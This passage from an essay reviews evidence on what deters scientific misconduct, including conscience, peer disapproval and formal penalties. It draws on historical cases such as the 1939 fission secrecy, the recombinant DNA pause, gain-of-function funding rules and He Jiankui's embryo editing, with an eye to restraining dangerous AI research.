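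Reviewers are hard to classify as a source of either formal or informal sanctions, because they are peers but act for a journal that can reject a paper under its own procedures. Expecting collaborators to notice made no detectable difference to either kind of misbehaviour, which somewhat weakens the idea that scientists behave well because close colleagues are watching. But Gopalakrishna and colleagues measured that expectation less reliably than any other factor, so they could have missed a modest effect.

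Respondents averaged 6.1 out of 7 for their own commitment to scientific norms, but 4.2 for the belief that their colleagues followed them. If people conform partly because they expect others to, as Bicchieri argues, a norm that nearly everyone supports can still be weak.

The University of Zurich's *What drives scientific misconduct?* describes an analysis by Vincent Oberhauser, Antonia Velicu and Heiko Rauhut of a survey of more than 15,000 researchers in Germany, Austria and Switzerland. Misconduct was less common among researchers who had internalised norms of integrity. It was more common among those who felt alienated from their work and those who thought misconduct brought high benefits with few drawbacks or risks. Unlike the Dutch team, Oberhauser and colleagues found no relationship between structural pressures in academia and misconduct.

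Most surveys treat commitment to scientific norms as a single trait, but *Why researchers cut corners* (Brooker, 2026) examined three of Merton's norms separately in a survey of 3,050 researchers who had volunteered for further studies. Researchers committed to universalism (judging claims on their merits, whoever makes them) and to organised scepticism reported fewer questionable practices, with standardized coefficients of −0.14 and −0.15. The coefficient for commitment to sharing findings with the whole community was only −0.04. Researchers who wanted fame or hoped to achieve social and political goals reported more questionable practices, with a coefficient of 0.11, about the same as for publication pressure.

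### Conscience and penalties in nine scenarios

Gordon (2014), in *Rational Choice and Moral Decision-Making in Research*, directly compared conscience with formal penalties as deterrents. Gordon gave 581 academics, nearly all psychologists and sociologists at 40 American research universities, nine scenarios about an untenured professor who needs publications. For each scenario, the academics estimated the probability that they would act as the professor did and rated how wrong the act was on a five-point scale. They also estimated the chance that someone would find out, and the chances of shame, embarrassment and various penalties if that happened.

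The table shows five of the scenarios. The third column is the share of respondents who judged the act wrong or very wrong, and the other figures are average estimates.

| Scenario | Would do the same | Judged it wrong | Colleague would find out | Shame if found out | Dismissal if found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing data to replace faulty observations | 3.5% | 94% | 32% | 91% | 28% |
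| Changing the study's sample without telling the ethics board | 9% | 64% | 36% | 71% | 9% |
| Taking the first authorship implicitly promised to students | 9% | 78% | 69% | 76% | 2% |
| Staying silent about a collaborator's conflict of interest | 18% | 78% | 31% | 63% | 5% |
| Adding a senior colleague as an author to win favour | 39% | 20% | 58% | 29% | 1% |

Respondents' moral judgment predicted their answers in all nine scenarios. Each step towards "very wrong" lowered the stated likelihood of misconduct by between 6 and 15 percentage points. A combined score for shame and embarrassment predicted the answers in eight scenarios. Formal penalties, from a letter of censure to dismissal, did so in only three, where their effect depended on the respondent's moral judgment. Gordon's coefficients imply that a ten-point rise in the expected chance of penalties would lower the stated likelihood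 of inventing data by about four points for someone who saw nothing wrong with it, but would make no difference for someone who thought it very wrong.

That pattern fits the moral filter of situational action theory, but for inventing data it rests on few people, because almost everyone condemned the act. The role of peers is also unclear. Gordon combined shame and embarrassment into one score and asked about both only on the assumption that someone had found out, so the score mixes conscience with fear of other people's opinion. She called these measures very crude.

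Formal penalties mattered even less in a larger follow-up. *Perceptions and predictors of questionable research practices in the social sciences* (Gordon and Harton, 2016) surveyed 1,735 academics at 107 institutions and added biologists and social workers. In all six scenarios, judging an act wrong was the strongest predictor of the answers, and expected shame also predicted them. Perceived harm, a new question, mattered in five scenarios, and the likelihood of discovery mattered in one. Expected sanctions had no overall effect.

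### How colleagues treat the accused

Widmann, Rose and Chugunova (2023), in *Allegations of Sexual Misconduct, Accused Scientists, and Their Research*, measured how much scientists punish accused colleagues in practice, which may be more or less than people expect. The version published in 2025 covers 210 scientists at American research universities who faced public allegations of sexual misconduct between 1998 and 2019. The team compared citations to articles the accused had published before the allegations with citations to other articles in the same journal issues (Rion, 2025, *Does the Scientific Community Sanction Sexual Misconduct?*). The older articles had not changed, so a relative fall in citations would reflect a change in how colleagues regarded the author.

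Citations to the accused scientists' work fell. Former co-authors and others close to them in the co-authorship network, especially men, cut back the most. The fall was smaller in more male-dominated fields, which suggests that a field's culture affects how severely its members punish. Compared with similar scientists who had faced no allegations, the accused went on to publish less, collaborate less and leave academic research more often.

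The citation result is unusually clear evidence of informal punishment, because no authority tells scientists whom to cite. The damage to careers is harder to attribute to informal punishment, because universities may have disciplined the same people.

It is less clear that colleagues punish scientific misconduct in this way. Maimone, Appel and colleagues compared both kinds of accusation in *Citation penalties following sexual versus scientific misconduct allegations*, using 31,941 publications by 172 accused and comparison scholars. Scholars accused of sexual misconduct lost citations within three years, but those accused of scientific misconduct suffered no significant loss, according to UC San Diego's *Scholars Accused of Sexual Misconduct Are Cited Less* (2025). If this result is right, scientists are surprisingly lenient towards the offence that most damages their own work. Rion, by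 contrast, notes that the loss in Widmann and colleagues' study was about as large as those earlier researchers had found after scientific misconduct. Maimone and colleagues had so few accused scholars in each group that they could have missed a real effect.

Both teams measured punishment after the event, which deters only people who expect it. An AI researcher at a company that publishes little has few citations to lose. Losing collaborators and job offers would hurt more. Former co-authors reacted strongly, which suggests that people who have worked with a researcher are the most likely to stop collaborating, unless they have joined the same project.

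### Companies

Restraint by individual researchers will achieve little if their company continues without them. Most of what is known about deterring companies concerns corporate crime, meaning illegal conduct by a company or by employees acting on its behalf, such as price-fixing or breaking environmental law. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) reviewed research on the legal and administrative measures governments use against it.

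Most of the average effects pointed towards deterrence, but few were statistically significant, and some measures seemed to make offending worse. Laws had a modest deterrent effect, but only in studies that compared companies or places at a single point in time. Less rigorous studies tended to show stronger effects, so the true effects may be smaller than the averages. Simpson and colleagues point out that corporate offenders generally run little risk of being caught, and that fines are often smaller than the harm done.

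Two years later, members of the same team published *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), a meta-analysis of 80 effect sizes from 58 studies. They sorted the measures into laws, punitive sanctions, regulatory policy such as inspections, and combinations of several measures. Only the combinations consistently deterred both individuals and companies. Regulatory policy was the only single measure with a significant effect on companies, and that effect varied with the type of study. In the 2014 review, regulatory policy had a consistent effect on individuals rather than companies, so it would be unwise to rely heavily on either result.

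Schell-Busey and colleagues suggest that combinations work better because corporate crime covers so many kinds of offender and behaviour. They recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education, backed by other measures. This can help a government decide how to regulate AI companies, but the analysis covered only what authorities do, so it doesn't show whether peers deter more than the law.

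Conscience seems to matter inside companies as well. Gordon cites a 1996 study by Paternoster and Simpson in which costs and benefits influenced people's intention to commit corporate crime only when moral considerations did not restrain them. Colleagues may be less of a deterrent, because corporate crime usually benefits the organisation and the people around an offender may see it as loyalty rather than wrongdoing. Someone who fakes data, by contrast, puts colleagues' reputations at risk and may ruin any work that builds on the results.

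### Why the findings differ

The findings conflict partly because the respondents were describing different people's behaviour. Burke's respondents gave their views on what makes misconduct likely, and the 613 American academics judged remedies for the profession. Both groups put formal enforcement first. When Gordon asked academics what they would do themselves, they put conscience first. Perhaps people believe that others need the threat of punishment but that they do not, and they may also be describing themselves too favourably.

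Self-reports of misconduct are unreliable. Gopalakrishna and colleagues note that in earlier surveys about 2–3% of researchers admitted to misconduct, while as many as 15.5% said they had observed it in others. Part of this gap may arise because several people can witness the same fraud, but part of it is probably concealment. Most of what is known depends on such answers. *Scientific misconduct, questionable research practices, and research climate* (Nazarovets, 2026) reviewed 229 survey and interview studies published since 2016 alone.

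The seriousness of the act also matters. In the Dutch survey, expected detection by reviewers was related to fraud but not to lesser breaches, and two of the three scenarios in which formal penalties mattered to Gordon's respondents involved serious misconduct. The most likely reason is that universities rarely punish minor breaches. Gordon's respondents put the chance of dismissal for adding an undeserving author at less than 1%, even if someone found out. If such an unlikely penalty does not deter people, that is little evidence about whether a well-enforced rule would.

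Even for fraud, the threat of formal punishment is weak. On average, respondents estimated a 16% chance that an administrator or oversight committee would discover invented data, and a 28% chance of dismissal after discovery. Multiplying the two averages gives roughly a 4% chance of dismissal. Gordon's surveys therefore compare conscience with formal enforcement as American universities practise it, which is much weaker than the licences and inspections some people propose for frontier AI.

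If Burke's results are right, seniority explains some of the remaining disagreement, because penalties will appear more important in a survey of mostly professors than in one of mostly doctoral students. The same results would make senior researchers the natural target for formal rules at an AI company. They also have more say over which projects go ahead, and juniors follow their example.

### Fraud and admired research

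All this evidence concerns conduct that scientists or employers have already agreed to forbid, such as inventing data. But a researcher who automates a large part of AI research has produced a true and useful result, and colleagues may admire it and offer her a better job. A reviewer looking for errors would find none. She hasn't violated Merton's norms either, because they concern how scientists test and share knowledge.

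Two of Gordon's scenarios suggest that academics will hold back from an act most of them condemn even when the risk of punishment is tiny, and that being seen by colleagues deters very little when the colleagues don't mind. Both scenarios involve authorship decisions that colleagues can see, and respondents put the chance of dismissal at no more than 2% in either. They put the likelihood of taking an authorship from students at 9%, and of adding a senior colleague who had not earned it at 39%. Formal penalties can hardly explain the difference. Respondents condemned the first act far more often, by 78% to 20%, and expected much more shame. The acts also differ in other ways, since the first has an obvious victim and the second pleases someone powerful.

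Dangerous capability research probably falls between the two, and exactly where depends on how many researchers believe it is dangerous. According to Times Higher Education, scientists at every level of seniority tended to follow the rules rigorously if they thought their research could cause real-world harm. Those scientists had rules to follow, and the people, animals or environment at risk were usually easy to identify. An AI researcher who doubts that her project could hurt anyone has neither of these reasons to hold back.

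## Temporary research pauses: nuclear fission, recombinant DNA and bird flu

Scientists have sometimes held back research that their colleagues admired and no law forbade. Nuclear physicists did so in 1939 and 1940, molecular biologists in 1974 and influenza researchers in 2012. In both biological cases, the US government later attached conditions to research funding, so we can compare voluntary and formal restraint in the same field.

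| Period | What scientists held back | Who imposed the limit | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | Publishing results on neutrons from uranium | Physicists, by private agreement | About three weeks |
| From 1940 | Publishing sensitive American papers on fission | A physicists' committee and journal editors | Until wartime secrecy replaced it |
| 1974–75 | Certain gene-splicing experiments | Biologists, by open letter | About seven months |
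| 2012–13 | Experiments on how bird flu spreads between mammals | Influenza researchers, by open letter | About a year |
| 2014–17 | Work that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | US government, through funding | About three years |
| From 2025 | "Dangerous gain-of-function" research on any pathogen | US government, through funding | Still in force |

The fission physicists gave up less than the recombinant DNA and bird flu researchers. They kept experimenting and only withheld their results. A breach of such an agreement is easy to see because it appears in print.

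### Nuclear fission

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it. If each split released enough neutrons to split further nuclei, the result would be a chain reaction and possibly a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist, wanted to keep Nazi Germany from learning whether this was the case. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* draws on the physicists' papers and on interviews to reconstruct what happened next.

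Szilard had no job and little influence. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered his first appeal with "Nuts!" Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and regarded publication as basic to scientific morality, a view much like the one Merton would describe three years later. But by mid-March, experiments at Columbia had shown that fission releases neutrons, and German troops had marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he agreed to abide by the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the group's papers.

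Szilard's circle then proposed a wider arrangement. Authors would still send papers to journals, to establish who had found what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Leading British physicists agreed, and so did a competing group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. The editor of the *Physical Review*, who was part of the plan, saw nearly every important American physics paper and could have spotted most American breaches before publication, but disapproval was the only punishment available.

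The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which had published its own first evidence of neutrons on 16 March. Joliot-Curie refused in early April. He believed in open science on principle, and he and his colleagues feared that rivals would publish first and take the credit, which would make it harder to raise money for work on nuclear power. They also found it hard to believe that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact whose only visible sponsors were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. Weart thinks the plan would have seemed more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to them about it. Fermi had written in February to say that he was working on fission, but had not mentioned secrecy.

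These doubts fit Bicchieri's view that people conform to a norm if they expect others to. An American news service added to them by wrongly reporting that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so the secret seemed to be out. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of the bomb project, instead attributed the refusal to a letter that reached the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Weart's account is probably more reliable because he worked from Joliot-Curie's own papers.

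A single refusal ended the plan. The Columbia physicists released their papers, and on 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and warned their governments. Both countries then began official research.

Szilard tried again after war broke out. The US government's uranium committee did almost nothing, but in April 1940 an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves. Szilard had already withheld his own paper on reactors, and he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a thesis that was already in proof. When he asked Fermi to keep quiet about how few neutrons carbon absorbs, Fermi lost his temper. The figure stayed secret only because George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked for it to be withheld. German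 scientists later made their own measurements, wrongly concluded that carbon would not work in a reactor, and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of.

Szilard sometimes implied that he had official authority when he did not. Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, had written a paper that suggested a route to plutonium, the easiest material for a bomb. Szilard told him that his own paper was secret, implying that an official policy existed, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

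Szilard could persuade only the people he knew about. In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission before printing them. His group released the harmless ones and circulated the rest privately. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission.

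The war had made the danger much more believable. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier. Breit's plan was also better designed than the one Joliot-Curie had refused, because once the editors agreed, physicists no longer had to trust one another, and those who complied could still claim to have been first.

It's unclear how long the committee depended on goodwill alone. Weart describes a scheme that physicists ran without government participation, but according to the Nuclear Museum, the new National Defense Research Committee under Vannevar Bush also blocked further articles on uranium in June 1940.

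The lack of published papers was also a clue that secret research was under way. TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had so little unclassified research to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist serving in the Red Army, noticed that articles on nuclear topics had vanished from foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on a nuclear weapon and wrote to Stalin to recommend building one, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. Soviet intelligence confirmed his conclusion.

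### Recombinant DNA

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan prepared for the US National Bioethics Advisory Commission, begins its account of the pause with an experiment planned in 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford, described a plan to put DNA from a monkey virus into bacteria. Robert Pollack, a biologist at the laboratory where she was taking a course, worried that the bacteria might pass on harmful genes. He rang her supervisor, Paul Berg, to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment.

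By 1973 other scientists had spliced genes in bacteria, and participants at a conference asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. The Academy asked Berg to lead the study. According to Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma*, his committee included James Watson, along with Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose work had opened up the field. In July 1974 the committee published an open letter, usually called the Berg letter, asking other scientists to join them in postponing two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses.

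Nobody inspected laboratories or threatened a penalty. Cook-Deegan reports no known breach of the voluntary phase, an impressive record that does not prove that every scientist complied. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and anyone who published a forbidden result would have exposed themselves, but a scientist who broke the pause and said nothing might never have been caught.

The Berg letter also called for an international meeting, which took place in February 1975 at Asilomar in California. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume, with safety precautions that matched the estimated risk. On the day the meeting ended, a new advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, adopted the meeting's draft conclusions as interim rules for federally funded work. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976, and from then on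 a scientist who broke them could lose a grant.

Critics such as the historian Susan Wright see Asilomar as a defence of self-regulation. In their view, the organisers defined the problem as laboratory safety, which molecular biologists could claim to solve themselves, and left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. The guest list gives the critics some support, because most of the people judging the risk wanted to do the research. Berg's committee invited about 150 people, mainly molecular biologists with a few lawyers. The 16 reporters present agreed to file no stories until the meeting was over.

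Cook-Deegan judges the guidelines more favorably, calling them a remarkable success because they adapted to new knowledge and scientists mostly respected them. The two views are compatible, because scientists can accept real limits and still prefer to write those limits themselves. They also had reason to expect that someone else would write them otherwise. Members of Congress had introduced two bills to regulate the research by March 1977, and introduced fourteen more over the next few years. People in the field took it for granted that one would pass, but none did.

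### Three cases under the guidelines

The first known breach was at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Early in 1977 two researchers there used a plasmid (a ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria) that NIH's advisory committee had approved but NIH's director had not yet certified. One of them, Axel Ullrich, used it to clone the rat insulin gene, the first mammalian gene anyone had cloned. He had been in the United States for only six months and apparently did not realise at first that approval and certification were different.

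In March, Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on the advice of his laboratory's head. He then repeated the work with a certified plasmid, which was technically inferior and less safe. The laboratory announced its success in May without mentioning the breach. After the journal *Science* exposed it in September, people began to ask how the group had worked so quickly. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Violations* (1977) noted that a Harvard group was taking much longer with similar experiments.

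At a Senate hearing that November, Senator Adlai Stevenson III warned the UCSF scientists that they would be responsible for bringing any new laws on all their colleagues. The university and NIH investigated and took no further action. Years later, a federal judge in a patent dispute questioned the findings of those investigations and concluded that the university's conduct made its patent unenforceable. An appeals court rejected the conclusion about the patent.

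Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School thought the dangers of recombinant DNA were imaginary and said so in public. An environmental group discovered that NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, and his grants for this research stopped for five months during the investigations. Investigators found muddled paperwork but no unsafe work, and none of the researchers in his laboratory said that he had broken the guidelines. Since he didn't believe in the danger, he must have complied for some other reason. The threat to his grants can't be the whole reason, because he had also kept to the voluntary pause, when breaking it would not have put a grant at risk. He may have cared what his colleagues would think of him, though Cook-Deegan doesn't say so.

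Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, deliberately broke the guidelines in 1980 when he put recombinant DNA into two patients with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy. He also broke the rules that protect human subjects, which Cook-Deegan considers a much more serious violation. Cline resigned as chair of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigation report whenever he applied for NIH money or proposed work with recombinant DNA or human subjects.

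Cook-Deegan thought that the main damage was to Cline's reputation, and that nearly all molecular biologists would still recognise his name more than fifteen years later. Formal enforcement contributed to what looks like a powerful informal sanction. Colleagues could condemn Cline with confidence because an official investigation had established what he did, and the penalty included showing the investigation's report to the people reviewing his proposals. His case therefore doesn't show how much colleagues would have punished him without an investigation.

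Institutions must still follow the guidelines as a condition of their NIH funding (NIH, 2026). In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards, including natural disease agents.

### Bird flu and gain-of-function research

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Ferrets catch flu much as people do, so the work suggested that H5N1 could cause a human pandemic. Experiments that give a pathogen new abilities of this kind are called gain-of-function research. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details of both studies.

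In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that might make H5N1 spread more easily. They said they wanted to explain the benefits of the work and give governments time to discuss it. The field was small enough for its members to know who could do such experiments, but there were no inspections or penalties. The researchers extended the pause and declared it over in January 2013. Those with American funding had to wait a little longer, until the US government published its criteria for supporting the work.

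The government, rather than researchers, initiated the second pause. After accidents with dangerous pathogens at federal laboratories in 2014, the Obama administration stopped new funding for gain-of-function work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It also asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. Reason (2025) describes the funding pause as reflecting once-mainstream fears of a laboratory accident. In December 2017, officials replaced it with a framework for reviewing proposals case by case.

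The rules changed again in May 2025, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accused researchers of evading earlier policies by interpreting them subjectively, and promised enforcement. Within days of the order, NIH refused new applications for such research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In June NIH began terminating or suspending existing support and said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

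The order gave officials 120 days to write a permanent policy, but they took more than fourteen months. The policy, issued on 20 July 2026, bans federal funding for research that could have serious consequences for society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes (United States Government, 2026). These outcomes include making a pathogen spread more easily, helping it evade treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Projects that only might produce such an outcome need approval through an independent review body.

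Scientists who apply for federal money must state in writing whether their work falls under the policy, and reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the answers that say it does not. If a funded project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Researchers and universities that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. These penalties are far heavier than anything the UCSF researchers faced, but the system still relies on scientists to report themselves honestly.

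Agencies had until about 17 November 2026 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspensions continue until both the guidance and the new review system are in place. They cover 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so some scientists doubt that the tuberculosis projects ever posed the kind of risk the policy targets.

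Even the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could prove either too lax or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology says the government should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

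Vagueness weakens a professional norm, but it can make a formal rule deter more research than intended. If breaking the rule could cost five years of funding, cautious researchers may avoid the whole area, including the harmless parts.

### Why scientists complied

Cook-Deegan thinks biologists kept to the recombinant DNA pause at first because they were worried about the hazard, and soon also because they understood that a breach could destroy public trust and threaten the whole field. This concern for the field differs from fear of personal punishment and somewhat from fear of disapproval. A scientist who broke the rules could prompt a law that restricted everyone, so colleagues had a selfish reason to disapprove. Stevenson made this point publicly when warning the UCSF group.

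The threat of regulation probably mattered more as time went on. The Berg letter came out almost three years before a burst of bills in Congress made the threat plain in 1977, and Pollack had called Berg even earlier. In 2012 a government advisory board was already objecting to the flu researchers' papers, and the researchers' open letter reads as an attempt to win support for the research before anyone restricted it. These are inferences from timing and from scientists' public statements, because nobody surveyed the participants about their motives at the time.

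Regulation explains little of the secrecy around fission research. In 1939 no government was threatening to censor physicists, and in 1940 the uranium committee declined to censor them. Fear of Hitler seems to have been the main reason. Peer pressure played some part, since the protests over the Berkeley paper helped to settle the question. But Fermi twice went along with secrecy that he thought was wrong, once because he had agreed to respect a majority and once because a senior colleague asked him to, and neither reason looks much like fear of losing respect.

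The pauses also required little sacrifice from many participants. Ullrich lost less than three months by destroying his first insulin clone, and his group still announced the result first. Fouchier and Kawaoka had finished their experiments before they paused, and both papers came out in 2012. Cook-Deegan suspects that biologists would have breached the recombinant DNA guidelines more often if the rules had been more burdensome or scientifically doubtful, because the rewards for cloning genes were so great.

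Researchers who had not yet established themselves stood to lose the most from giving up publication. In his dealings with the uranium committee, Szilard argued that these physicists should be compensated, perhaps with a supplement to their salary. Nobody set up a fund for this. Breit's promise to preserve manuscripts' original dates solved part of the problem, but an unpublished manuscript in a committee's files does little to help a young physicist find a job.

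### Goodwill and grant conditions

There were no known breaches of the voluntary recombinant DNA pause and two known breaches of the guidelines tied to funding. This doesn't show that goodwill worked better, because the pause lasted only seven months and covered a few experiments that most biologists could not do. The guidelines applied for years to a fast-growing field, and they created paperwork that outsiders could check. An environmental group looked into Thomas by requesting NIH's files, which it could not have done in 1974.

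Voluntary pauses also depended on persuading nearly everyone who could do the work. The Berg committee and the flu researchers did so for a while, but Szilard failed to persuade one laboratory. Funding rules do not need unanimous support. Many scientists disliked the 2025 suspensions, and the projects stopped anyway. But officials can stop the wrong projects, and researchers who think a rule is foolish have less reason to report an honest mistake.

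Conditions on funding bind only people who need the money. Cook-Deegan found that companies and other privately funded researchers followed the recombinant DNA guidelines voluntarily, which suggests that norms can extend a rule to people it doesn't legally bind. In human embryo research, however, private clinics carried on without government money when the US refused to fund work on in vitro fertilisation, and a congressional agency concluded in 1988 that officials had lost their most direct means of preventing unacceptable practices.

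The gain-of-function policy has the same weakness. It acknowledges that stopping privately funded work would take a new law, and in the meantime it only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar oversight. Other countries set their own rules, and *Beyond Fauci* (Patnaik, 2026) describes oversight of such research as overwhelmingly national and fragmented. Companies pay for most frontier AI research themselves, so a condition on government grants would affect little of it.

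## Lasting prohibitions: germline editing, mirror bacteria and biological weapons

The physicists, molecular biologists and flu researchers who paused their work expected to resume it, or at least publish it, before long. A lasting prohibition has to restrain even scientists who enter the field years later and never agreed to it, and it has to hold after the forbidden work becomes easy. Biologists have tried to establish such prohibitions on creating genetically edited children and, since 2024, mirror-image bacteria. Governments went further with biological weapons and signed a treaty banning them.

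### The line against edited children

Heritable genome editing, or germline editing, means changing the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that a child carries the change in every cell and can pass it on. Editing a patient's blood or liver cells affects only that patient. The usual tool is CRISPR, which is adapted from bacteria and cuts DNA at a chosen spot. It sometimes cuts in the wrong place, and it may edit only some of an embryo's cells, a problem called mosaicism. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that doctors can safely remove only a few cells from an embryo for testing, so they can't be sure that the rest are sound.

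In December 2015 an international summit in Washington tried to limit human germline editing. Its organising committee included Paul Berg, who had led the call for the recombinant DNA pause, and Jennifer Doudna, whose laboratory had shown how to turn CRISPR into an editing tool. The committee's statement, *On Human Gene Editing* (National Academies, 2015), called it irresponsible to use germline editing in patients until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the proposed use was appropriate. It allowed laboratory research on embryos to continue as long as nobody used them to start a pregnancy.

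Nobody had the job of deciding when society had reached a consensus. Early in 2017, a committee of the US National Academies made the limit even less clear. According to Cohen (2019), in *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’*, the committee concluded that trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were vague.

### He Jiankui's experiment

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, knew these arguments firsthand. In January 2017 Doudna and William Hurlbut, a bioethicist at Stanford, held a small meeting in California on the ethics of gene editing and invited him to speak. He Jiankui told the audience that creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems would be extremely irresponsible, but five weeks later he applied for ethical approval to do so.

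He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to infect immune cells. A child without a working copy should be resistant to the virus. The medical case was poor, because the fathers he recruited had their HIV under control and clinics can wash sperm to keep the virus from reaching the child. He said he wanted to spare the children of stigmatised families from infection later in life.

Seven members of a hospital ethics committee appeared to have signed He Jiankui's application. The hospital later said that the committee had never met and that the signatures were probably forged. A Beijing AIDS charity helped find volunteers, and the first consent meeting took place on 10 June 2017. Eight couples enrolled. A court found that He had forged documents for the ethics review and that the doctors who implanted the embryos did not know they had been edited, according to the South China Morning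 Post's *China’s gene-editing ‘Frankenstein’ jailed for three years in modified baby case*.

The first transfer failed. By April 2018 one of the women was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls in October. His own data showed that one twin still had an unedited copy of the gene, so she would have no protection against HIV. A second woman later gave birth to a third edited child.

He Jiankui meant to announce the births alongside a published paper. But *MIT Technology Review* broke the story on 26 November 2018, after one of its reporters found the trial in an official Chinese registry, where He Jiankui had posted it.

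### The people who knew

Ryan Ferrell, his publicist, listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was going on. Cohen interviewed some of them and saw some of their emails.

| Confidant | What he learned | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Efcavitch, biotechnology executive | The plan, early on | Asked why he would risk his career; later secretly hoped that the experiment would fail |
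| Stephen Quake, his former supervisor at Stanford | The plan, early on | Advised against it, then urged him to get proper approval; congratulated him on the pregnancy |
| Steve Lombardi, business consultant | The ambition to edit embryos, in August 2017 | Warned him to deal with the ethics; approached possible investors |
| Matthew Porteus, paediatrician at Stanford | That an ethics panel had approved the study, in early 2018 | Rebuked him for at least half an hour |
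| Craig Mello, Nobel laureate | The pregnancy, in April 2018 | Objected by email and asked to be kept out of the loop |
| Pei Duanqing, member of the 2015 summit committee | The implanted embryos, a few months before the news broke | Strongly criticised him, according to two unnamed sources |

Most of these men told He Jiankui they disapproved, which is what people who rely on professional norms hope colleagues will do. But Porteus objected after the trial was well under way, and Mello and Pei objected after a woman was pregnant. They also objected in private, so He Jiankui kept his reputation and his collaborators.

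Their reasons for going no further varied. Porteus assumed he had talked He Jiankui out of it. Hurlbut, who also knew of the ambition, hoped a friendly relationship would slow He down. Yu Jun, a genome scientist who sat in on the first consent meeting, told Cohen that he hadn't known about the plan to implant embryos and that what happened in the room was none of his business. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) reports that others said they had been unsure what He intended. It also can't have been obvious whom to tell, since a professor in California had no authority over a hospital in Shenzhen.

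He Jiankui seems to have expected admiration. His ethics application compared the project with in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which had won a Nobel Prize. Many Chinese scientists felt they were competing with the West and so had more reason to do eye-catching work, according to The Economist's *The affair of the gene-edited babies rumbles on*. Efcavitch thought he was much more likely to end up a villain than a hero, and warned him about his career. So he had been warned, and either didn't believe the warning or thought the reward was worth the risk.

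People disagree about whether a clearer rule would have stopped He Jiankui. Benjamin Hurlbut, a historian of biomedicine and William's son, blames leading scientists for not drawing a clear enough line, and thinks the 2017 report helped to bring the experiment about. Some of the people who wrote that report reply that He Jiankui ignored their criteria, and one of them, Alta Charo, doubts that a call for a moratorium would have changed his mind. Both views have some merit. When Charo asked him about the criteria that November, he said he had complied with all of them, so the vague wording did help him to justify himself. But he also forged an ethics certificate, so he knew that he was supposed to have one.

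### Disgrace and prison

Within a day, more than 100 Chinese scientists signed a declaration calling his research crazy. Editors at *Nature* cancelled their review of his paper, MIT Technology Review later reported. He lost his university post and the leadership of his company.

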